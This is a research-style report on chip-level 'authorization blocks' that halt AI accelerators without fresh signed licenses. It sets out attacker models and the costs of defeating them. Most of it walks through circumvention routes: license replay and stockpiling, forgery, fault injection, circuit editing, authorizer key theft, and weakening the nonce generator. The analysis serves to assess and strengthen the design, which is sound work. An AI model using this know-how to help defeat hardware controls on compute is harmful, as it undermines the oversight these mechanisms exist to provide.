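# Circumventing a chip-level off-switch: attacks on authorization blocks and the role of physical tampering

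## What is an authorization block, and what would count as defeating it?

An authorization block is a small circuit inside an AI chip that lets part of the chip work only while the block holds a valid license. A license is a cryptographically authenticated message that permits a set amount of chip use. The authorizer that issues it might be a national regulator or a group of states acting under an agreement. If the authorizer stops issuing licenses, the chip stops computing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most detailed version of the idea, with thousands of "security blocks" in every chip, each making its own check.

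Authorization blocks are meant to keep some control over chips after they leave the factory. Thieves and smugglers can take a chip where no inspector will see it, but a chip that needs fresh licenses is worth much less to them. An authorizer could also withhold licenses more widely, for instance if a common method of AI development turned out to be dangerous. But the person holding the chip has time to open it, measure it and interfere with it, so the scheme's value depends on how hard the blocks are to get around.

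The chips discussed in this report are AI accelerators, processors built for the huge volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as a typical quantity for training a leading model. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts and manages its hardware.

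A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message, but cannot feasibly work out the private key. An authorizer can therefore sign licenses in a guarded building while every chip carries only the public key, and reading that key out of a chip does not let anyone forge a license.

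### From a stream of keys to thousands of circuits

*Crypto-fed Computation*, an undated forum post, describes the loosest form of the idea. The computing cores would need a steady stream of cryptographic keys, and without it they would slow to a small fraction of their capacity or stop. In one of the post's sketches, each core has a fixed set of built-in puzzles, each with one secret number as its answer. Each answer allows a set number of operations and works only once, which limits the total computation the core can ever do. The writer, who disclaimed expertise in chip design, wanted evasion to require changes "tantamount to remanufacturing" the chip.

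Two policy reports from January 2024 developed this idea into proposals a regulator might use. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed an "operating license". A dedicated security module would block the chip unless its owner periodically renewed a license from the manufacturer or a regulator. Ten days later, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) proposed offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper for the research organization RAND. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty hardware governance mechanisms, that this version would cut an unlicensed processor to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial product, through which customers buy licenses that unlock functions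 of a chip. Any such scheme needs a license, a meter that tracks use, and a way to slow or stop the chip when the license runs out.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of an authorization block that a manufacturer might ship quickly. Each license is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. The example license grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which lasts a little under six days at two billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a license that names this chip, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any license already used. The firmware records the license as used and adds its cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

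The mechanism was attractive because it could be developed quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and thought that chips already sold might receive the mechanism as an update within a year. Based on Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary features already, including a check that the firmware is genuine and a guard against loading an older version.

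A firmware check is weak because one program makes one decision for the whole chip. An attacker who corrupts that decision, or the memory that records spent licenses, can use the entire processor. Petrie pointed out in the 2024 paper that a single flawed signed release could stay exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before that release. Petrie also conceded that, without hardware changes, physical attacks remained possible, though perhaps too expensive to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

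Petrie's 2025 design responds to these single points of failure. It moves the check from software into circuits and repeats it thousands of times across the chip, so corrupting one check gains an attacker very little. The design takes longer to deploy, because authorization blocks can only go into chips that designers have yet to finish, whereas an update can reach chips already running in a data center.

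### One license cycle

When a chip with authorization blocks powers on, every block starts with a usage allowance of zero. The allowance is a counter that determines whether the block lets anything happen. Each block gets a nonce, a number used once, from a true random number generator (TRNG), a circuit that turns physical noise into random bits. Other circuitry on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.

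If the authorizer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature against the public key built into its circuit and checks that the license matches the nonce it issued. If both checks succeed, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.

From then on, each authorized operation lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its essential logic, which is the ordinary chip function it controls. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Other blocks might perform additions. This logic should be simple enough to fit in a tiny circuit and important enough that the chip's results are wrong without it.

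The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises only with a valid license, and falls by one with each operation. The essential logic stops whenever the allowance is zero. If the chip powered on with any allowance at all, its owner could keep restarting it and never need a license. The drawback is that honest owners lose whatever remains of their allowance whenever the power goes off.

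Under these rules, a license measures work rather than calendar time, so a block needs no trustworthy clock, and a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance. If the authorizer stops granting licenses, the chip therefore keeps working until the holder has used up the remaining allowance. Smaller licenses shorten this delay but require lawful owners to renew more often. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop a data center.

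Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, so the messages can travel over any network or on a hand-carried storage device, and the circuitry that gathers them on the chip needs far less protection than the blocks. The amount of data is small. Petrie puts the outgoing nonces at about 10 kilobytes, which at 16 bytes per nonce is consistent with a chip that has several hundred blocks. Even ten thousand blocks would send only about 160 kilobytes.

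### Why the chip must stop by default

An authorization block works like a deadman's switch, a control that stops a machine when the operator lets go, such as the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed. The chip halts when its licenses lapse. Petrie rejects the alternative of sending a shutdown command because nobody can reliably deliver one to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection. A thief could block such a command by disconnecting a cable, but doing the same to a chip with an authorization block would only bring the halt closer.

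An authorization block differs from most of what is now called a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026) uses the term for systems that let an organization rapidly interrupt a harmful incident, at any level from a data center's power supply to a single network address. Whoever orders such a shutdown has to find out where the incident comes from and who has the means to stop it. An authorizer who withholds licenses doesn't need to know either, but can't stop anything within seconds.

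Nvidia's Sentry, which Lacsina (2026) describes in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, runs on data processing units separate from the processor that runs the AI agent. It monitors the agent and can quarantine it within milliseconds, but it does not make the accelerator itself depend on a license.

### The size budget

Petrie estimates the size of an authorization block from the part that checks signatures, because the random number generator, the counter and the essential logic are all small by comparison. That part uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used signature scheme, and engineers have built circuits for it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is fewer than 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would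 be one two-millionth of the chip. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip.

Petrie treats that figure, a share of transistors, as a share of chip area. The two can differ because designers can pack memory cells more tightly than irregular logic, and the transistor count leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licenses. Even if the blocks took up several times more area, they would still cover no more than a few percent of the chip. The added design work is probably a bigger problem. Petrie concedes that thousands of added blocks could complicate the physical layout, where engineers already struggle to get every signal to its destination in time, and proposes placing the blocks where signals have time to spare.

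### How far the design has come

The embedded block is still a proposal. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, a grade for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype (technology readiness levels 2 and 3 of 9). The CNAS report estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure its simpler arrangement, a single security module, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips carried such mechanisms. Petrie gives no schedule for the blocks, but says that hardware takes years to design and manufacture and that new accelerators take even longer to replace old ones.

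The nearest thing to a prototype since then is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote a shutdown module in register-transfer-level code, which engineers use to describe a circuit before laying it out, and verified it for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module correctly authenticated its trigger messages and rejected repeated ones. It took about 1,376 clock cycles per message and would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. That area is about what Petrie predicts for one block, but the cryptography differs, so the result only loosely supports Petrie's estimate.

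The device Forzani built is different in other respects. It disables or slows the chip when it receives a message to do so, which means it is not a deadman's switch. It also stores a secret key, unlike the main block in Petrie's design.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Forzani, Ma and other Princeton colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and found that restricting parts of its memory system could cut performance by up to 80%. Their threat model allows an attacker physical access to the chip but assumes that nobody can alter its hardware, so it excludes the tampering that an authorization block has to face. They note that enforcement mechanisms in this field are still largely policy proposals. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype of the licensed, many-block design in silicon or circuit code. Claims about how it would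 resist attack therefore rest on its structure and on experience with other chips.

### Five ways to defeat it

An attacker defeats authorization blocks by getting useful computation out of a chip beyond what the authorizer has granted. Buying accelerators that never had blocks evades the policy but does not defeat the circuit. Petrie's stated aim is to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so a laboratory that spent months freeing one chip would have learned something valuable but would not yet have defeated the system at that scale.

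Petrie's tables list ten threats, seven against the hardware and three against the organization around it. Two of them, destroying the authorizer's keys and cutting its communications, would disable lawful chips without unlocking any. The other eight fall into five types of attack, grouped by the part of the license cycle they target.

The easiest attack to attempt is reusing a license. The attacker needs only a genuine past license and a block that will accept it again, which the nonce is meant to prevent. Forging a license requires a weakness in the signature scheme, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer or, in variants of the block that store secrets, theft of those secrets. To guard against forgery, Petrie proposes mixing blocks that rely on different schemes, including some that use no cryptography.

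An attacker may also avoid or disrupt the check without attacking the cryptography. To avoid it, the attacker could find work that the chip can do along paths that no block controls. The designers would have to audit the layout to rule out such paths. To disrupt the check, the attacker could use fault injection, or glitching, which disturbs the chip, for example through its voltage or with light, so that it makes an error during the check. The main defense against glitching is to have many separate circuits that would all have to fail.

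Altering the circuit is harder. After the chip is sold, an attacker would have to cut or add connections on it with laboratory tools such as a focused ion beam, which is called circuit editing. An attacker who acts before the sale would have to corrupt the design or the factory so that the chip ships with a weakness built in. Against circuit editing, Petrie relies on how fine modern circuits are and on placing the security logic right beside the essential logic, so that a careless edit ruins both. Sealed enclosures add further protection. The proposed defense against a corrupted factory is to take apart and image a sample of finished chips.

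The last way to defeat the block is to compromise the authorizer. A thief who obtains the private key can issue unlimited licenses, and every block will accept them because their signatures are valid. A smuggler might get a similar result for a few chips by lying on a license application. The chip's circuitry can't prevent either attack. To counter key theft, Petrie proposes organizing the authorizer so that several independent parties must cooperate to sign a license and different batches of chips use different keys.

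## Who would try to defeat it, and how much must it withstand?

Petrie designed authorization blocks with two attackers in mind. The main one is a clandestine project outside any government, with about $1 billion to spend and serious hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips in bulk without anyone noticing. The more ambitious case is a state that possesses the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, may know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses, and may already run laboratories for taking chips apart. In both cases, the blocks are meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

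An adversary here is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. Adversaries are covert if they have to avoid notice and overt if they do not mind being seen breaking the rules. CNAS combined this distinction with the attacker's budget to describe three contexts for controls built into chips. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a great deal but still want to avoid detection. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very large sums and are indifferent to discovery.

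Ansari distinguishes between commercial, non-state and state attackers. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, would mostly look for weak firmware and flaws in the license-checking logic. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries could add physical attacks, such as glitching a chip's voltage or measuring its power use to extract secrets, though Ansari expects them to do this selectively. States can also edit circuits, probe individual wires and reverse-engineer a whole chip.

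Petrie's billion-dollar project fits awkwardly in the middle tier because it is meant to work at industrial scale. Judging by the space such defenses take up in smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for the defenses this tier calls for, such as glitch detectors and circuitry that hides telltale patterns in power use. This is a fair objection because Petrie's figure covers little beyond the signature circuit, but the chip has room for blocks several times larger.

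### What the attacker can risk

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the attacker's position changes with the purpose of the controls. The paper is about a different device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which seals an AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. An off-switch would face much the same attackers.

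Under domestic oversight, the likely attacker is an AI company acting covertly. Any employee who knows about the tampering could expose it, so the company can involve only a few trusted people. If inspectors check chips at random, the company can tamper with only as many as it could plausibly report lost, unless the tampering is hard to see. These limits are loose, though. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests.

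When states use the hardware to verify a treaty, the attacker is a state, but it still has to act covertly, because open cheating would be obvious without the hardware. It can assign hundreds of specialists to the attack. It may also have helped design the hardware and planted a subtle weakness in it.

Enforcing a treaty is harder than verifying compliance because the state may stop pretending to comply. It then no longer has to fear whistleblowers or inspectors, and it can put thousands of experts to work and apply whatever they find to all its chips. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient that hardware is tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. For enforcement, they want it to be tamper-responsive as well, so that it detects interference and disables the chip before the attacker gets through. An off-switch meant to hold a state to an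 agreement is an enforcement tool, so it has to meet this stricter standard.

Petrie's clandestine project would keep its stolen chips where no inspector will ever look, so it would not need to hide traces of tampering on them. It would still have to hide the project itself, including its staff, its purchases of specialist equipment and its electricity use. That secrecy limits how fast the project can work, but not what it can do to any one chip.

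### How many chips the attacker needs

The number of chips an attacker must break depends on the attacker's aim. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device. A few are enough to start breaking rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model, while developing a model outside the rules takes a large number. An off-switch mainly guards against large-scale use, so it can remain effective after a number of compromises that would defeat a device meant to keep a secret.

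Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips may be too high, though. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, but Petrie and Aarne also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. An attacker who unlocked about a fifth as many chips as Petrie's threshold could have matched that run. If training becomes more efficient or each chip more powerful, attackers will need even fewer chips.

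Compromising more devices also makes a covert attacker more likely to be detected. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. For 10,000 devices it is above 99.99%. The testers must still recognize the fault in a sampled device, which is harder than getting one into the sample.

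### What an attack would cost

Petrie and Aarne say that the reach of a hardware attack depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. A simple model captures most of this:

total cost = *F* + *N* × *c*

Here *F* is the cost of finding a method that works, *N* is the number of chips the attacker wants, and *c* is the cost of each usable chip, including chips ruined along the way. Suppose each attempt costs *w*, succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise destroys a chip worth *v*. The attacker then needs 1/*s* attempts on average for every usable chip, and all but one of those attempts ruin a chip:

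*c* = *w*/*s* + *v* × (1/*s* − 1)

Some attacks are expensive the first time but cost almost nothing to repeat on other chips. A stolen signing key works on every chip that accepts it, and a flaw in the license-checking logic affects every chip of that design. Other attacks, such as circuit editing, require new work on each chip. The table compares the two kinds for 10,000 chips. All inputs are illustrative assumptions, and both columns use the same research cost so that only the cost of repetition differs.

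| Assumed figures | Found once, then copied | Repeated on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a method (*F*) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Work per attempt (*w*) | $100 | $50,000 |
| Chance of success (*s*) | 100% | 50% |
| Value of a ruined chip (*v*) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Cost per usable chip (*c*)** | **$100** | **$130,000** |
| **Total for 10,000 chips** | **$51 million** | **$1.35 billion** |

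On these figures, a project with $1 billion could easily afford the copied attack but not the repeated one. But if the success rate rose from 50% to 90%, the repeated attack would cost about $640 million, within the budget. If the project spends $50 million on research, it can afford any method that costs less than $95,000 per usable chip. Nobody can yet say whether a real attack would cost less than that, because no chip with authorization blocks exists to test.

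The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design are meant to make each chip more expensive to attack. Suppose an attacker must alter 1,000 blocks on a chip, and a single failure ruins it. If each alteration works 99.9% of the time, 37% of the chips survive. If each works 99% of the time, about one chip in 23,000 does. This assumes that failures are independent and that the attacker must alter every block. Petrie is inconsistent about the second assumption, saying in one place that an attacker must get past every block and in another that disabling the majority would be enough. The difference matters less than the attacker's precision, since even 500 alterations at 99% would leave fewer than one working chip in 100.

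Adding authorization blocks does not stop an attack that can be repeated on every block. A valid license signed with a stolen key unlocks ten thousand identical blocks as easily as one. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about states: editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible", so the more serious danger is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture that spreads through a whole production run. Ansari does not estimate the cost of working chip by chip, and a cost of $1.35 billion would not deter a determined state. A shortage of suitable machines and skilled operators might delay it longer than the cost would.

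Attacking a given chip is also likely to get cheaper as the chip ages. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper. New generations of chips partly offset this with smaller features and more layers of wiring, but chips already in the field don't gain these protections. A design that is barely too expensive to attack when the chip is sold may become affordable to attack during the chip's working life.

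### How secure is secure enough?

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* sets the strictest standard. It calls for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without leaving the device permanently inoperable, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. It argues that punishment is useless if the violation has already led to a catastrophe, and that rivals will keep racing unless each is confident that nobody can cheat. Hardware this strong would also remove the need for chip registries and human inspections.

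Ansari asks only that breaking the hardware cost companies and non-state groups more than complying would, and that it leave evidence inspectors can find when a state does it. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. Petrie and Aarne likewise want circumvention to cost more than it is worth "for most actors in most circumstances". They would back up the hardware with inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where imperfect verification still raised the cost of cheating. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after signing it.

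The flexHEG proposal has moved toward the looser standard. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) still aim for hardware that can resist states, but they concede that nobody could justify treating the protections as essentially flawless before the technology has been widely used. Early versions may have to compromise on security, and occasional physical inspections will probably be necessary in practice.

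Some of the disagreement is about terminology. O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as impossible to tamper with given the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, so even the strictest standard depends partly on cost. The substantive disagreement is over which attacker the off-switch must withstand, and whether the risk of getting caught can count as part of the defense.

"Costlier than compliance" is also a poor standard for some attackers, such as thieves, who can't comply because no authorizer would knowingly grant a license for stolen chips. While a company can compare the price of breaking a chip with the price of obeying the rules, a thief would compare it with the price of getting computing power elsewhere, such as by renting it under a false name or buying older chips that have no blocks.

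Both standards have problems when a state acts overtly. Chips that met the memo's standard would withstand the state's attacks, leaving it with hardware it could neither use nor unlock. But it would be hard to know that the chips met the standard. Years of failed attacks by hired testers would be good evidence, but the state could then assign thousands of experts, some with knowledge the testers lacked. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to manufacture advanced chips could also gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the protections, however secure its existing chips are.

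The looser standard is much less useful against a state that acts openly, because such a state does not fear detection. If the authorizer has already decided to withhold licenses, the state also has no price of compliance to compare with the cost of an attack. It would only weigh that cost against the value of the computing power, and the cost depends heavily on whether the attack can be copied from chip to chip. With the assumed figures above, unlocking a million chips would cost about $150 million if the attack could be copied and about $130 billion if it had to be repeated on each chip. Against such a state, it therefore matters most that the design has no flaw that works on every chip and that nobody can steal a key that unlocks them all.

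If only repeated attacks remain, the off-switch still delays the attacker, and detection becomes useful again because it warns everyone else. In a simple game-theoretic model by Petrie and colleagues, states keep to an AI agreement if the others would notice a defection early enough to hold the defector's chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The result also requires that the parties put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more and value winning less than 1.5 times as much as preserving the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on the model's simplified payoffs, but they suggest that an off-switch that took a state a year to defeat could be enough to sustain an agreement, even though it would fail the memo's test.

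## Can an old license be used again?

A digital signature shows that the authorizer wrote a license and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the chip has used the license before. A copied file is identical to the original, so its signature remains valid no matter how many times it is used. A chip that checked only signatures would run forever on one license meant to last six days. If the license didn't name a particular chip, the chip's owner could also load it onto ten thousand others.

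The chip needs a way to tell a new license from an old one. It can keep a record of the license numbers it has already used. It can advance a permanent counter whenever it accepts a license, and accept only licenses issued for its own identity and current count. Or it can generate a random number, called a nonce, for each request and accept only a license for that nonce. The first two methods are safe as long as an attacker can't restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, and the third requires only that the random numbers don't repeat.

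### Records and counters in the firmware design

Petrie's 2024 firmware design records the highest serial number among the licenses the chip has used. The chip has to store that number while the power is off, but an attacker can usually rewrite ordinary flash memory. If the chip signs the record, the attacker can't forge one but can still restore an earlier, correctly signed record from before the chip used the license.

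A better place for the record is the one-way counter that many chips already use to block older firmware. It sits in eFuse memory, where the chip can change each bit only once. A simple counter uses up one bit per license, and Petrie expected existing chips to have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. With the example license of just under six days, five years of continuous use would take about 315 bits. To cover the same period, a chip with 100 spare bits would need 18-day licenses, and a chip with 30 would need two-month licenses. Restarts use up bits faster, because each one forfeits the rest of the current license. Longer licenses use fewer bits, but they let a chip keep running for longer after the authorizer stops issuing them.

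The firmware design also depends on each chip having an identity number that its owner can read but not change. If owners could change it, they could give thousands of chips the same number and run them all on one license. The record of used licenses would not prevent this, because each chip would be using the license for the first time. Petrie suggests that a chip without a built-in number could generate a random one and store it, but this again requires memory that an attacker can't rewrite.

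An owner can stockpile genuine licenses instead of copying them, then run the chips on them later if the authorizer stops issuing new ones. A state planning to leave an agreement would have good reason to do this. Neither a record nor a counter prevents stockpiling, because the chip uses each license only once. Petrie proposes that the authorizer issue more licenses only after seeing a device attestation, a report on the chip's state that the chip signs with a private key stored inside it. The attestation would show that the chip had used its earlier licenses, but an attacker who extracted the key could fake it.

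For chips without secure memory, Petrie offered a fallback in which the chip puts random data in each request and waits for a signed reply. The 2025 design makes this the main method.

### What the random nonce changes

A block that uses random nonces doesn't need a permanent record of past licenses, so an attacker has no record to rewrite and the block can't run out of fuse bits. A license for one chip also fails on every other chip, because their blocks have generated different nonces. The 2025 design therefore doesn't need to give each chip an identity to prevent licenses from being copied between chips.

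A drawback of doing without identities is that a chip can't prove that a nonce came from it, because the main block stores no secret. The owner of 1,000 registered chips could leave 100 of them idle and submit nonces from 100 smuggled chips in their place. The authorizer would still control how much computation it licensed, but not which chips performed it.

The nonce also prevents most stockpiling. An owner can't save licenses for later, because each one works only with the block's current nonce. But to avoid pauses, a block must accept a new license before the old one runs out, so an owner could build up a large allowance inside the block. A cap of perhaps two licenses' worth would prevent this. A thief would lose the allowance when unplugging the chip, so the cap would matter mainly for a state that hoarded allowance in its own data centers and never turned the chips off.

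### The odds of a repeated nonce

Petrie uses nonces of 128 random bits, which can take 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, different values. A new nonce is dangerous if it matches one that the authorizer has already licensed, because the old license would then work again. Petrie puts the number of past licenses at 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, based on 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licenses a day and five years. Those factors actually multiply to 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>, a tenth of the stated figure. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses when estimating chip area, the stated figure would be right. The chance of a match is negligible either way:

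3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>−26</sup>

3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>−25</sup>

An attacker can improve these odds by drawing many nonces, but not enough to make reuse practical. If someone held every license ever issued and could make all 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips draw a new nonce every second, the first match would still take about 30 million years on average. It would unlock one block for the length of one license.

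This calculation assumes that all 128 bits are random. A faulty generator could produce 128-bit nonces that take far fewer than 2<sup>128</sup> values. The usual measure of this randomness is min-entropy, −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely value. If all values are equally likely, a nonce with 48 bits of min-entropy has 2<sup>48</sup> possible values. The table shows the chance that a new nonce matches a past one in this case.

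| Truly random bits in the nonce | Chance of a match, 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> past licenses | Chance of a match, 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> past licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−26</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |
| 96 | 4.6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| 64 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 48 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 32 | Near certain | Near certain |

The generator could thus lose half its randomness and matches would still be rare. Below that, the margin disappears quickly.

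Having many blocks also helps, because the attacker needs a match in every block that the chip depends on. If each block has a 12% chance of matching, the chance that 1,000 blocks all match after the same restart is effectively zero. This holds only if each block keeps its nonce until it receives the right license or loses power. If an attacker could make a block draw new nonces on demand, they could unlock the blocks one at a time.

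### How a ring oscillator makes random bits

Petrie proposes to draw the nonce from a ring oscillator, and cites a design that needs only 70 transistors. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, which are gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Because the number is odd, the signal comes back reversed after each trip around the loop, so the output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Random motion of electrons makes the time for each trip vary slightly, a variation called jitter. A memory element reads the output at times set by a slower clock. If enough jitter has built up since the previous reading, nobody can predict whether the next one will be a 0 or a 1.

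Lubicz and Skorski (2024), in *Improved phase noise measurement for multi-ring oscillator based TRNG*, give an example in which one oscillator cycle takes 33.4 nanoseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 nanoseconds. Random deviations grow with the square root of the number of cycles, so the typical deviation reaches a full cycle after about 12,000 cycles, or 0.4 milliseconds. A generator that took one bit at that interval would produce a 128-bit nonce in about a twentieth of a second. Designers who need random bits faster have to read the oscillator sooner and accept less randomness in each bit. An authorization block can wait, because it needs a nonce only every few hours or days.

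### Why the generator is hard to check

A computer program can produce a fixed sequence that passes the usual statistical tests for randomness, even though anyone who has the program can predict every bit. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, conclude that tests on the output alone can only be a sanity check. Estimating entropy reliably requires knowing the physical process inside the circuit.

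*DH-TRNG* (2025) lists power supply fluctuations and environmental changes among the causes of jitter, along with thermal noise. An attacker who holds the chip controls its power supply and surroundings, so part of the jitter is not random to them. Lubicz and Skorski therefore leave out noise that affects the whole chip, and they warn that including it can greatly overstate the entropy. They remove it by measuring oscillators against each other, so that shared disturbances largely cancel. Measuring all three pairs among three oscillators then lets them work out how much jitter each one contributes. Their model covers only thermal noise, but *Modelling 1/f Noise in TRNGs via Fractional Brownian Motion* (2024) explains that low-frequency noise also creates dependencies over time, which a reliable estimate has to take into account.

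A nonce has to meet weaker requirements than a secret key. *Security Evaluation of Physical Random Number Generators* (Schindler, 2008) distinguishes random challenges from secret keys, and says that the main task of challenges is to prevent replay and the basic requirement is that the numbers show no statistical weaknesses. The block sends its nonce out openly, so the nonce doesn't have to be secret, but it does have to be unpredictable. An owner who could work out a block's future nonces could request licenses for them early and stockpile them.

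Outside interference can badly weaken these generators. Markettos and Moore (2009), in *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators*, cut the number of possible keys from a secure microcontroller from 2<sup>64</sup> to 3,300. If a 128-bit nonce lost the same fraction of its entropy, it would have about 11 million possible values. In the worst case, every block would draw evenly from the same 11 million. The owner of 10,000 chips, each with 1,000 blocks that renew twice a day, would then receive 20 million licenses a day. After about nine days, the saved licenses would cover virtually every possible nonce, and the owner would no longer need the authorizer.

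Combining each random nonce with a block identity would make reuse much harder. A saved license would then work only in its original block, and a block that renewed twice a day would need about 15,000 years to generate 11 million nonces. But the manufacturer would have to write a different number into every block after making the chip. Petrie hardwires the public key partly to avoid this kind of configuration step, which can be done wrong, accidentally or deliberately.

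### Combining sources and testing them

Petrie suggests combining several noise sources with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when its two input bits differ. If the sources are independent, the result is at least as unpredictable as the best of them. But copies of the same circuit may fail together. In *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator*, a single local disturbance strongly affected a generator built from fifty ring oscillators.

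The main standards come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) completed a three-part series in September 2025. NIST (2018) published the part on noise sources in January 2018. The technical reference for the German standard, AIS 20/31, reached version 3.0 in September 2024, and manufacturers have been able to use it for certification since then, according to BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*.

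NIST allows the entropy of combined sources to be added together only if the sources are independent, such as when they are in separate cryptographic modules. It would be hard to argue that two ring oscillators side by side in one tiny block, on the same power supply, are independent. A block designer would do better to combine circuits that rely on different physical effects.

Both standards also require health tests, which check the noise source while the device is in use. NIST requires tests at start-up, continuously during operation and on demand. Its continuous tests include one for a value that repeats too many times in a row and one for a value that becomes too common. The German standard requires a start-up test, a test for total failure and an online test fitted to the model of the noise source. According to Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing*,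 a manufacturer can claim at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per output bit for the German standard's strongest class of generator. At that rate, a 128-bit nonce has at least 125 bits of min-entropy, which makes a match about six times as likely as in the ideal case, though the probability is still negligible.

An authorization block that detects a failure can withhold its nonce, and the chip then stops by default. But if each of 10,000 blocks on a chip had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at start-up, 1% of starts would include at least one. The block would need to be able to rerun the test, or lawful owners would lose working chips.

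Large manufacturers still make mistakes with random number generators. AMD (2025) confirmed that some forms of the random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return zero too often while reporting success. AMD could fix the processors with updates, but nobody can update a block built from fixed circuits. If such a block always produced zero as its nonce, a single license could be reused to unlock it indefinitely.

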